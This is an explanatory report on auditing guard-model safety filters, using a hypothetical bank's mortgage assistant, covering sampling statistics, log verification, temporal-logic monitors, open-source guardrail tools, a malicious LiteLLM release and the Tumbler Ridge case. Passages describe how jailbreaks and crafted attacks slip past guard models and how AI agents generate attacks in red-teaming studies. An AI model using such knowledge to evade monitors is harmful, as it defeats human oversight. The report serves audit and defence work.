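In a test of design, the auditor assesses whether the filter would reduce the risk if everything worked as described. The auditor reads the policy, the criterion engineers derived from it, the thresholds and the plan for outages, and looks for violations that could get through without any malfunction. If the criterion leaves out something the policy forbids, the design is faulty even if the filter runs perfectly.

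A test of operating effectiveness covers the whole audit period. A live demonstration during the auditor's visit shows that the filter can work, but the filter might have been off on other days. It makes sense to test the design first, because an auditor who finds a serious design fault can report it before anyone pays for thousands of reviews.

### Working through the month's records

The auditor starts by tracing a request from the customer's message to the delivered reply. The auditor should choose the request, because the bank would tend to offer one that went well. It is better to trace four requests: one whose reply the filter passed, one whose reply it blocked, one whose reply a reviewer released, and one for which the guard model timed out. At each stage, an engineer shows the auditor the record and the code that wrote it. For the disputed reply of 12 March, this would reveal whether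 the recorded delivery time came from the program that delivers replies.

The auditor next compares the live configuration with the approved one. Today's settings are not enough, so the auditor lists every combination of guard model, policy, criterion and thresholds that appears in March's events, and checks that each was approved before its first use. The invented bank approved its thresholds on 2 March and its deployment on 6 March, so any check that used those thresholds on 1 March ran without approval. The bank also ran at least two versions of the control that month, so a recall figure for the second version would not apply to the first five days.

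The auditor then reruns a sample of logged items with the recorded guard model, criterion and server settings. Some verdicts will probably differ from the log, because a model can give different verdicts even when run twice with identical settings. The auditor can measure this normal variation by running the same 500 items twice. If the two runs differ on 1% of items but the logged verdicts differ from both on 8%, the recorded configuration is probably wrong. A perfect match shows that the record is accurate, but not that the verdicts were right.

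The auditor must follow flagged cases to closure. Software can check all 10,890 of them for simple requirements, such as a reviewer's decision on every held reply, but a person has to judge the quality of those decisions. If the auditor reads 59 randomly chosen closed cases and agrees with every decision, the auditor can be 95% confident that reviewers decide wrongly in fewer than 5% of cases. For each confirmed violation, the auditor also checks whether the bank opened an incident, contacted the customer and made any necessary change to the policy or threshold.

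It also helps to work in the other direction, starting with customers' complaints, because these come from outside the filter. The auditor can take the complaints about March and look for the matching events in the log.

### Why the number of flags is a poor guide

At 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the hypothetical bank's filter flags 10,890 requests a month, of which only 900 (8.3%) are real violations.

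Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, had five language models judge whether AI agents' tool calls matched the tasks users had set, then calculated each model's precision if 1% of calls were attacks. GPT-4o-mini, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, had the highest precision of any single model at 22.7%, so about three in four of its blocks would be false alarms. The paper's text attributes this figure to the best local model in one place, but its table gives that model, Qwen2.5-14B, only 9.3%. Having GPT-4o-mini recheck whatever a smaller model blocked raised precision to 32.8%.

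The bank's hypothetical filter would have a precision of 48% if 1% of its requests were violations. At the bank's rate of 0.1%, GPT-4o-mini's precision would fall to about 3%. Ge's figures are also uncertain. They come from the Chinese version of the test, and on the English version GPT-4o-mini's precision was 7.3%. Its false positive rate of 3.2% on the Chinese version is based on about 15 mistakes in 464 harmless calls. The true rate could plausibly be from 1.8% to 5.3%, which would put precision between about 15% and 34% if 1% of requests were violations.

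An auditor might hope to work backwards from the number of flags to the number of violations. Let p be the share of requests that the filter flags, θ the true share of violations, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Flags come either from violations that the filter catches or from harmless requests that it wrongly flags, so

p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

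θ = (p − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language models that grade other models' answers. With the bank's figures, the corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, which matches the true count of 1,000 violations.

Now suppose the false positive rate in March was really 0.9%, but the auditor still assumes 1%. The filter flags only 9,891 requests, and the estimate becomes

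(0.009891 − 0.01) / 0.89 = −0.00012

or minus 122 violations. If the rate was really 1.1%, the same formula gives about 2,122 violations. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f moves the estimate by more than the entire number of violations. Even to estimate f that precisely, the bank would need about 38,000 correctly labelled harmless requests.

This problem arose in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers estimated one of the error rates from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate. This avoids a negative estimate, but a reader could mistake the zero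 for evidence that there are no violations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies another danger. If r and f are close together, the denominator is small, which magnifies any error in the numerator. The bank's denominator is 0.89, large enough to avoid this problem. The bank's difficulty is that violations are rare. Its reviewers would do better to read the flagged requests and count the real violations.

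### The violations that nobody flagged

Reviewers who read all 10,890 flagged requests can count the 900 violations the filter caught, but not the ones it missed. Recall would be 90% with 100 misses and 50% with 900, but the flagged requests would be the same in both cases.

So someone has to read unflagged requests. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and find no violations. If a share q of all unflagged requests were violations, the chance of finding none would be

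(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is no higher than 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of items reviewed gives approximately the same limit. But 0.1% of 989,110 is about 989 missed violations, so the filter's recall could be as low as 900 / (900 + 989), or 48%. The bank would have paid for 100 hours of reading, at two minutes a request, and the auditor still could not rule out that the filter misses half of all violations.

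| Unflagged requests reviewed | Violations found | Upper bound on misses | Lowest plausible recall | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 989 | 48% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 297 | 75% | 333 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 99 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 256 | 78% | 1,000 |

To show that the filter misses no more than about 100 violations, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged requests and find no violations. But if the filter does miss 100, a sample of that size will contain about three of them on average, as in the last row. So even if the filter's true recall is 90%, reviewers will usually be unable to prove it after 1,000 hours of reading. The bank and its auditor could realistically set a target of 75% for this filter, but a target of 90% would almost guarantee a failed audit.

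These bounds depend on the log being complete and the reviewers making no mistakes. Reviewers should work without seeing the filter's verdict, which could sway them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the model's verdict on its labelling form pulls human labels towards that verdict. An auditor can also mix some known violations, unmarked, in with the items under review and count how many the reviewers catch.

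### Reading where the misses are likely

If the guard model's scores are informative, most missed violations should have scores just below the threshold, so reviewers can save time by reading a larger share of those requests. Suppose 19,110 unflagged requests scored between 0.2 and 0.5, just under the bank's review threshold, and contain 80 of the 100 misses. The other 970,000 unflagged requests scored below 0.2 and contain the remaining 20 misses.

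The auditor might have reviewers read 2,100 requests from the first group and 7,500 from the second. Each reviewed request represents about nine requests in the first group and about 129 in the second, so the auditor multiplies the violations found in each group by that number. Nine violations in the first group and none in the second would give an estimate of about 82 missed violations. With these numbers, 9,600 reviews estimate the total about as precisely as 30,000 reviews of randomly chosen requests.

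The saving applies more to the estimate than to the guarantee. Even if none of the 7,500 requests sampled from the second, low-scoring group is a violation, that group could still contain up to 388. The auditor can't ignore it, because a jailbreak that the guard model completely misses may score close to zero.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has applied this idea every day for over a year at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. It estimates what share of the content people view breaks a policy. Each item gets a sampling weight

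w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly each of these affects selection, and ε is a small positive number that keeps even the lowest-scoring items in the draw. The calculation then divides by each item's chance of selection, so the extra sampling does not bias the result. The risk score only helps choose the items and never serves as their label.

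Pinterest has a language model label the sample, which it says is about 15 times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. But Dobi and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of views are violations, which is also the bank's rate, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured violation rate, and it estimates the model's error rates on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample.

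At the bank, a labeller that accurate could check 30,000 unflagged requests and flag about 33 for human review, of which about three would be real violations. That would save nearly all of the 1,000 hours. But the labeller might miss the same violations as the guard model, especially if both learned from similar data, so people should also read a sample of the requests that neither model flagged. User complaints are no substitute for this work. Pinterest found that its measurements correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

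### Checking a log against formal rules

Some rules concern the order of events, and software can check those on every record without any sampling. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The bank's rule that a held reply must not go out before a reviewer allows it would be

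always (held → (not sent until allowed))

The TRAC method has two parts. A labeller marks which of the relevant events happened at each step of the log. A monitor then rewrites the rule after each step to contain only what still has to be true. For example, once the software holds a reply, the rule gains the obligation "not sent until allowed". If the next event is "allowed", the obligation disappears. If it is "sent", the rule becomes false, and TRAC reports a violation and the steps that led to it.

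The monitor has three possible verdicts: violated, satisfied, and neither yet. It can never return "violated" for a rule that staff must eventually close every flagged case, because a case that has been open for months might still close tomorrow. The auditor has to write a deadline into the rule so that the monitor can detect a violation.

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from AI agents in three simulated settings: planning truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and doing school science experiments. Over 40 runs, they compared it with language models that read the log and the rules and reported violations. TRAC with a small model as its labeller matched or beat the largest models working alone. Giving those models the correct label for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble reasoning about the sequence of events than recognising individual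 ones.

A second experiment varied the distance between two related events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, even on a simple rule. The strongest models handled the simple rule but became less accurate on a complex one as the gap grew. They also lost accuracy on complex rules when checking up to 20 at once.

The models in the first experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The comparison also favours TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels. Reading an ambiguous rule differently from TRAC counted as an error. Labelling was only 77% to 79% accurate on the truck logs.

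Many of the bank's rules don't require a labelling model, because the log already records when a reply is held, approved or sent. Alamdari and colleagues prove that with perfect labels, TRAC never reports "violated" or "satisfied" wrongly. Rules about content, such as whether a reply gave advice, still require a language model, and the verdicts on those rules are the ones the auditor doubted to begin with.

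### Auditors with AI assistants

Formal rules can check only for failures that someone has already thought of. To find new failures, auditors try to provoke them, and AI can help. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, built a system in which one AI agent suggests attacks, another marks possible failures in the responses, and a third drafts the report. The human auditor makes the final decision at each stage. The researchers tested the system with 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of work. Each student had 12 minutes to attack a shopping assistant with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it, in varying order.

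The average success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents' help to 14.2% with it, and the students tried a wider range of attacks. However, 35 students had no successful attacks in either session. Attacks that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the agents were available (12.9%, compared with 4.4% without them). The students may have learned from the agents' suggestions, although some said the suggestions narrowed their thinking.

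The later stages are more concerning. The second agent marked a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students recorded the same category as the agent in 264 of them. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. Yet they judged only 51 attacks successful, so they often kept the agent's category for exchanges they did not count as successful attacks. An auditor reading such records later would have trouble telling which judgements were really human.

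The success rates are uncertain because each student decided whether an attack had worked, and in the assisted sessions did so after seeing the agent's opinion. Park and colleagues suggest that in future, experts who don't know which session an exchange came from should judge the results. The students also attacked a shopping assistant rather than a safety filter. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help inexperienced auditors find things to try, but it also gives reason not to let AI write up the findings.

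Park and colleagues also interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems for online retail. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could replay a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted evidence about the auditing agents, since fewer failures might only mean that the agent suggesting attacks was out of date. For the bank, this means recording the versions of the auditor's tools as carefully as those of the filter.

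### Black-box testing and deeper access

In a black-box test, the auditor sends messages to a system and examines its replies without seeing how it works. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders can do this without the company's cooperation. An auditor who uses ordinary customer accounts also gets the service that customers get rather than a version prepared for inspection.

Black-box tests have serious limits for a safety filter. If the mortgage assistant declines to recommend a loan term, an outsider usually can't tell whether the filter blocked a bad draft or the main model never wrote one. The bank could have switched the filter off, and the test wouldn't reveal it if the main model behaved well. The test also covers only the day the auditor runs it, so it can't show what happened in March. Verma and colleagues add that the law gives independent auditors too little protection against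 lawsuits.

With the bank's cooperation, the auditor can put prepared drafts directly into the output check. If the filter catches all 300 drafts that break the advice rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of drafts like those. This takes far less work than reading 30,000 unflagged requests, but the result applies only to drafts similar to those tested. In Ge's experiment, GPT-4o-mini caught 93% to 95% of the standard attacks but only half of 30 that Ge had written to evade detection. Prepared drafts can expose a weak filter quickly, but the auditor still needs a sample of real traffic.

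Brundage and colleagues argue that public information and public products are not enough for rigorous assurance, and they define four levels of confidence based on how much the auditor must rely on the company's own statements. They regard the first level as the best of current practice and the second, which requires more access to internal information, as a near-term goal for leading developers. They say the highest level, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, is not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but their argument holds for the bank because recall in March can't be estimated without the March logs.

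An auditor who inspects the bank's internal records relies on the bank to supply them, and the bank can influence what the auditor looks at. Inspecting records therefore works best alongside testing the filter from outside. For example, the auditor could send 200 messages through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who run the filter, so that the bank can't prepare for the test. The auditor would then check that the log shows each message with the correct time, text and reply. A missing message would cast doubt on every figure calculated from that log.

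Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If an engineer changes the bank's threshold on 1 April, the recall estimate remains valid for March, but the bank should stop citing it as evidence about the filter it now runs.

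## How organisations use open-source safety tools for compliance

Much of the software that the bank and its auditor need is free to download. Anyone may read, run and change the code of open-source software. Many guard models also have public weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters and run it on their own computers, although the developer may keep the training data private. An open tool can produce evidence about a filter, but the bank's staff still have to store that evidence, connect it to the policy and show that somebody acted on it.

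### What each kind of tool contributes

| Kind of tool | Examples | Evidence it produces | The organisation's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model with public weights | Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | A verdict, sometimes with reasoning | Policy, threshold, testing, storing the verdict |
| Framework that runs checks | NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI | Which checks ran and which one blocked | Turning on the recording; linking checks to approvals |
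| Gateway | LiteLLM | Which filters ran, for which team, and which failed | Keeping all traffic on the gateway |
| Review console and rules engine | ROOST's Coop and Osprey | A reviewer's decision and the reason for it | Training reviewers; sampling unflagged cases |
| Compliance as code | OSCAL Compass | Controls and test results in a form that software can read | Running the controls and the tests |

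A guard model does not store its verdicts, so other software must save them. IBM's product page advertises the Granite 4.1 guardian models as "Built for enterprise compliance", but its documentation for the Granite Guardian family suggests using the main models for jobs such as risk assessment, monitoring and spot checks, where a moderate delay and cost are acceptable. For live filtering with tighter limits on delay and cost, IBM suggests much smaller models, such as one with 38 million parameters that recognises hate, abuse and profanity. That model would not detect breaches of the bank's rule against mortgage advice, so the bank has to accept the delay of a larger one.

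Frameworks such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI let developers write down which checks should run. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and safety in AI, describes both. In Guardrails AI, developers set constraints on a model's output using its own dialect of XML, a text format for structured data. NeMo Guardrails has a small programming language, Colang, for controlling a conversation over several turns. An auditor can read these files to learn what the organisation intended, then compare them with the traces of what ran.

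Some safety checks may not produce a trace. NeMo's early-release engine, IORails, has two ways to run a check without generating a reply. According to NVIDIA, `check_async()` produces a full trace, while `check()`, which makes the program wait for the result, produces none. A developer who chooses `check()` for convenience could leave the auditor with no record that the check ran.

Even with an open-source gateway, the bank may send customers' conversations to another company if it turns on a tool that connects to a commercial service. LiteLLM lists about fifty filters and related tools that work with its gateway, and most of them connect to such services. One built-in filter instead detects sensitive data in a request and sends the request to a model on the organisation's own premises. Another, which removes passwords and other secrets from requests, is only for paying customers, so not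 everything in the product is open source.

ROOST, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for online safety, has the closest thing to a ready-made review system. Its console, Coop, sends flagged content to a reviewer, shows the context and records what happened. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* explains that administrators can limit what each role may do and require moderators to select a policy reason before they act. The required reason is the most useful of these features for an auditor because it connects a decision to a rule, although a hurried reviewer can pick the first reason on the list.

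ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, began at the chat company Discord and applies automatic rules to events as they happen. When ROOST published its plans for 2026, Osprey was processing hundreds of millions of events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. The plans include a "shadow mode" for testing rules. When Coop 1.0 came out, it still ran separately from Osprey, so a reviewer's finding did not automatically change the rule that had flagged the case. Somebody at the organisation has to update the rule and record the change.

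Coop was built for online platforms, and one of its main functions is to report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A bank could use its queues and decision records, but would have to adapt it to hold a mortgage assistant's replies.

Compliance as code means writing controls and their test results in a format that software can check. OSCAL, from NIST, is one such format, and OSCAL Compass is a set of open tools built around it. Baracaldo and colleagues mention it as a way to write compliance policies that users can understand, and note that it has a different purpose from their own schema, which specifies what a model's replies may contain. The bank could use it to record that the advice filter is a control, who owns it and when it last passed a test, though a recorded pass could still come from a poor test.

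### Lawyers and engineers writing policy together

Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM tested their policy schema with the people who would have to use it. In the first of two trials, they prepared 102 draft policies, deliberately imperfect and partly overlapping, and gave them to six people with experience in law, cybersecurity and AI. Five debated and edited the drafts. The sixth, who had real authority over such decisions in the organisation, did not join the debate but approved or rejected the results as if they were about to go live.

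The group reduced its 102 policies to 80. Most of the reduction seems to have come from merging duplicates and regrouping risks, though the approver also rejected some policies because the risk did not need mitigating in the scenario. The reduction shows that the group could tidy a messy collection and reach decisions. It gives little evidence of whether the remaining policies were good, and nobody tested them on real users.

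The engineers mostly discussed changes in git, while the lawyers commented in chat messages and meetings. The lawyers were more careful about wording and often brought documents to support a change. This is awkward for an audit because git would show that someone had replaced "advice" with "recommendation" on a certain day, but the legal reason might be recorded only in a chat channel that the company deletes after a year.

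In the second trial, three other legal experts wrote a new policy. One chose a risk that he thought was missing, wrote a draft and revised it with the other two. They understood the format easily, but copied the file into Microsoft Word because it was easier to edit and track changes there.

Both groups mostly left the fields for the version, the exception and the type of reply blank. The empty version field is the smaller problem, because git records the versions of the policy. The Word file is a bigger problem, because its tracked changes form a second history outside git. If someone pastes only the final text back, an auditor can't see who proposed each change. The bank could let its lawyers keep using Word if someone files each marked-up draft with the approved version and fills in the missing fields before approval.

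IBM had to keep versions because the ISO 42001 audit of its Granite development required them. This is one company's account of one audit, but it is a rare public example of an auditor asking for this kind of record. Baracaldo and colleagues say the versions also helped them track which training data they had generated from which definition of a risk.

The trials had nine participants and no comparison group, so they can't show that the schema works better than an ordinary document. They are still useful evidence of how people behave when given such a tool.

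### What auditors and executives report

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same lead author as the audit-trail design described above, examined the tools AI auditors use. The researchers interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who audit AI or build audit tools, and classified 390 tools. They stopped collecting tools in September 2023, three months before Llama Guard appeared, so the list is out of date, but the working problems the interviewees described are probably less dated.

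About 78% of the tools were free and open source, partly because the researchers could find only tools that someone had listed publicly. They found 184 tools for setting or managing standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 116 for measuring performance, but only two for communicating an audit's results and none for cleaning or managing audit data. Yet one government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and which could sensibly be joined. The bank's auditor would have the same problem with a column called `score` and no note of its scale.

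Many interviewees built their own tools, some because they found that existing ones complicated the job or could not handle the volume of data. For an auditor inside one company, the reason was more political. The auditor's team controlled the testing infrastructure, so colleagues could not easily go elsewhere for a more convenient answer. But home-made tools need upkeep. A journalist complained that web scrapers break constantly, and suggested putting expiry dates on audit tools so that nobody relies on an outdated one.

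Several interviewees wanted open methods that others could inspect and repeat. This matters most for tools that measure performance, but 30% of those were proprietary, compared with 22% of tools overall. Another interviewee described a "culture or communications gap" between legal and compliance staff and engineers, and IBM's trial had a similar problem.

Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees, all in North America and Europe, through professional contacts and referrals. These people were active in auditing and willing to talk about it, so they may well be more critical of existing tools than the average compliance officer.

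Stanford University's AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey ran a broader survey of business leaders in 2024 and 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of organisations with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, and the share in which no department had primary responsibility for governing AI fell from 9% to 5%. In 2025, 36% said ISO 42001 influenced their decisions. The most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge and training, named by 59%, while 48% named budgets or other resources.

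Those last two figures are relevant to open-source tools, which are free to download but need capable staff. Thirty-six percent of respondents also said that gaps in tools and controls for responsible AI stood in the way of using AI agents at full scale.

The survey provides weaker evidence on whether these measures reduce harm. A quarter of respondents in 2025 credited their policies with a decrease in incidents, up from 17% the year before. But in each year 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, and the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Better detection or wider use of AI could explain the rise. These figures are executives' reports about their own companies, and Stanford HAI doesn't give the number that run a safety filter, open or commercial, so the survey can't support a claim that most companies now use guardrails.

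### A malicious release of an open gateway

On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. The company believes the break-in started with Trivy, a program it used to scan its software for security problems. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's.

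PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. A company was at risk if it had installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or if another program had installed it automatically. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were unaffected, as were companies that ran the official Docker image, a ready-made package in which every component has a fixed version.

LiteLLM paused new releases, brought in Google's security firm Mandiant and published fingerprints of the versions it had verified. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that its staff found no sign of tampering in the last 20 versions, and that another firm, Veria Labs, reviewed this independently. The company now signs its Docker images so that customers can confirm an image came from LiteLLM.

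An attack like this could damage the log's value as evidence as well as the bank's security. A gateway handles every message and usually holds the passwords for the bank's language models. If the same machine held the key that signs the filter's log, the bank would have to treat that key as stolen, and signatures on later entries would prove very little. With a dated record of what it had installed, the bank could find out in minutes whether it was exposed. Without one, it might have to replace every credential on the gateway to be safe.

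### What adopting an open tool involves

The download takes minutes, but the bank needs to do seven other things before it can rely on the tool as a control.

1. Name an owner. One person should be responsible for the tool and have the authority to take it out of service. The engineer who first installed it is a poor default, because engineers change jobs.

2. Pin the version. The bank should fix the exact version of the code, the weights and everything they depend on. If it runs Granite Guardian through Mozilla.ai's software wrapper, *GraniteGuardian*, it has two things to pin. NVIDIA also recommends pinning the tracing software, because the names of recorded fields may change. After an unnoticed change of name, a monthly report that counts blocked replies could fall to zero while the filter was working normally.

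3. Review the licence. Granite Guardian and IBM's policy tools have the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Meta releases its Llama models under licences of its own, which add conditions, so the bank's lawyers should read the one for the exact version of Llama Guard. They should also check the licences of any training data or test sets the bank plans to use.

4. Validate the tool on local data. Engineers test the pinned version on the bank's own labelled conversations. The bank should keep some of these out of any later training, or they will be useless as a test.

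5. Plan for security updates. A pinned version doesn't change, so it doesn't receive repairs either. Someone has to read the project's security notices and decide how quickly to act on each. Waiting a day before installing any release that isn't urgent would have been enough to avoid the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

6. Retest after every upgrade. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same labelled sample, and reviewers read the cases on which they differ. This applies to the framework and gateway as well as the guard model, since an upgrade could change which checks run or what happens when one fails. The old version should stay in storage.

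7. Make an entry in the governance platform, the software that holds the organisation's AI inventory, approvals and audit evidence. The entry should link the tool to the risk it addresses, the approved policy, the test results and any incidents. It also needs a date for the next review, for the same reason that the journalist wanted expiry dates.

Most of this applies to a commercial filter too, but its supplier may do some of the work, such as security updates, and the bank can ask for proof in the contract. With an open-source tool, this work generally doesn't get done unless someone at the bank does it.

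### Open tools or a commercial service

The most familiar argument for open tools is that outsiders can inspect them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a filter in production use, shows why this matters. It tested five configurations on the same 2,000 turns of conversation, of which 996 should have been blocked. The best configuration missed 20 of these and the worst missed 488. The paper publishes its test set but withholds the exact instructions that the live filter receives, for security and commercial reasons. Since results depend so much on the configuration, good results in the paper don't tell an outsider how well the live filter performs.

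Security is a fair reason to keep a guard model closed, because an attacker who can download it can try thousands of jailbreaks on it in private. A bank that uses a public model can reduce this risk by keeping its criterion and threshold private. A commercial supplier can show its instructions to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, so the auditor's access depends more on the contract than on the licence.

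Being able to rerun old versions is a better reason for an auditor to prefer open weights. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, so the bank can keep every version it has used on one inexpensive disk. If a customer sues in 2029 over a reply from March 2026, an expert can run the same model on the same text. With a hosted service, the supplier may have replaced the model by then, and the bank could not rerun the old one from its logs.

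When the whole chain runs on the bank's own machines, messages about debt and divorce never leave the bank, and it has one fewer supplier to check. The bank loses these advantages if even one connector links the chain to an outside service.

Cost is harder to judge. ROOST quotes an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users, which estimates that self-hosting Coop cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST doesn't show the calculation, and the figure covers only tools. A company that hosts its own software also has to pay people to keep it running.

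Commercial services offer support, contracts and certificates. A contract can require the supplier to provide support at night, give notice before changing the model, keep logs for a set time and help with an incident report. A volunteer project has no such obligations to its users, and the EU's AI Act exempts many open-source suppliers from the duty to help makers of high-risk systems. But a contract mainly settles who pays after a failure, and a bank remains responsible to its customers and its regulator whether it uses a commercial service or an open-source tool.

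Certificates are less useful than they appear, because an ISO 42001 certificate doesn't measure how well a filter works. Buyers also don't always have to choose between openness and certification, since IBM's Granite models are open and developed under a certified process. Many companies sell support for open software, so a bank can have a support contract and still have access to the model's weights.

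A bank with its own engineers should probably run an open guard model on its own servers and pay for support for the gateway. This keeps old versions of the model available and leaves routine maintenance to someone else. A small lender with two people in its technology department would do better to buy the whole service. Its contract should let it export every verdict with the score, threshold and model version, and should require the supplier to keep each retired model available for as long as customers can bring a claim.

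## What public data and real cases show about filters and logs

Companies publish very little about how the filters on their language models perform in use. The largest public record of filtering comes from social media, because EU law makes online platforms report each moderation decision. Most public information about language model filters comes from lawsuits and security researchers' reports, which are more detailed but usually focus on cases where something failed.

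### Hundreds of millions of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. Article 24(5) requires the platform to submit that statement, without undue delay, to the European Commission's public database. Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for a whole period. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), these must include the error rate of automated moderation. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database "revolutionary" compared with reports and audits, because outsiders can use it to study individual decisions.

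*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, or about 41 a second. The researchers checked whether the statements were internally consistent and whether they matched the platforms' transparency reports. Both checks found problems, and a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent. The platforms also reported markedly different levels of automation. These differences are a poor guide to how the platforms actually moderate, because they arose partly from some platforms following the database's rules more closely than others.

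The figures on automation are the most troubling for anyone auditing a filter. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, yet marked no action in the database as fully automated. This may be an innocent difference in definitions. One team might call a decision fully automated if no person looked at the post, while another might call it partly automated because people wrote the rule and can hear an appeal. An outsider can't tell which definition was used for each number.

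The database had no field to show that a decision concerned an account rather than a piece of content. The 2023 study reported this gap, and the 2025 paper still describes it. Platforms had to file such decisions under "other" and explain them in free text, so counting account bans requires interpreting millions of written explanations.

Even accurate statements would not show a filter's recall, because a harmful post that the filter missed produces no statement. The error rates in transparency reports can have a similar gap. If a platform counts an error whenever it reverses an automated removal after a complaint, its error rate covers only wrongful removals that somebody contested.

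The DSA also makes the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The first audits came out in late 2024. An auditor with access to a platform's software is much better placed than a researcher to find out why two sets of figures disagree. But the opinion concerns compliance with the Act's obligations, so a positive one does not mean anyone measured how many violations the filter missed.

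Little of this applies directly to language models. A chatbot's reply normally goes to one person and nobody publishes it, so a bank whose filter blocks a draft has no statement to file. Most of the detailed findings also date from the database's first months, and reporting may have improved since. The difficulty with definitions does apply, and it could easily be worse for language models because the DSA gives platforms one form to fill in, whereas the EU's AI Act lets companies decide what most logs contain. If regulators collected "blocked" counts from fifty banks, only some would include trial runs and crashed checks.

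### Four kinds of failure

Cases show details that a table of totals can't, such as who read a warning and what they did next. It helps to sort the failures into four kinds. In a detection failure, the filter does not flag something it should. In an escalation failure, the filter flags the problem, but the warning does not lead to adequate action. In a recording failure, the log has no usable entry for something that happened. In a retention failure, the organisation deletes a record that somebody later needs, or keeps one it should have deleted.

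### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. According to a B.C. government statement (2026), 27 people were wounded.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's fullest explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI decided against a referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the detection system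 scans for misuse, including use that may further violent activities.

Both sides agree that OpenAI staff discussed contacting the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff considered a referral. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

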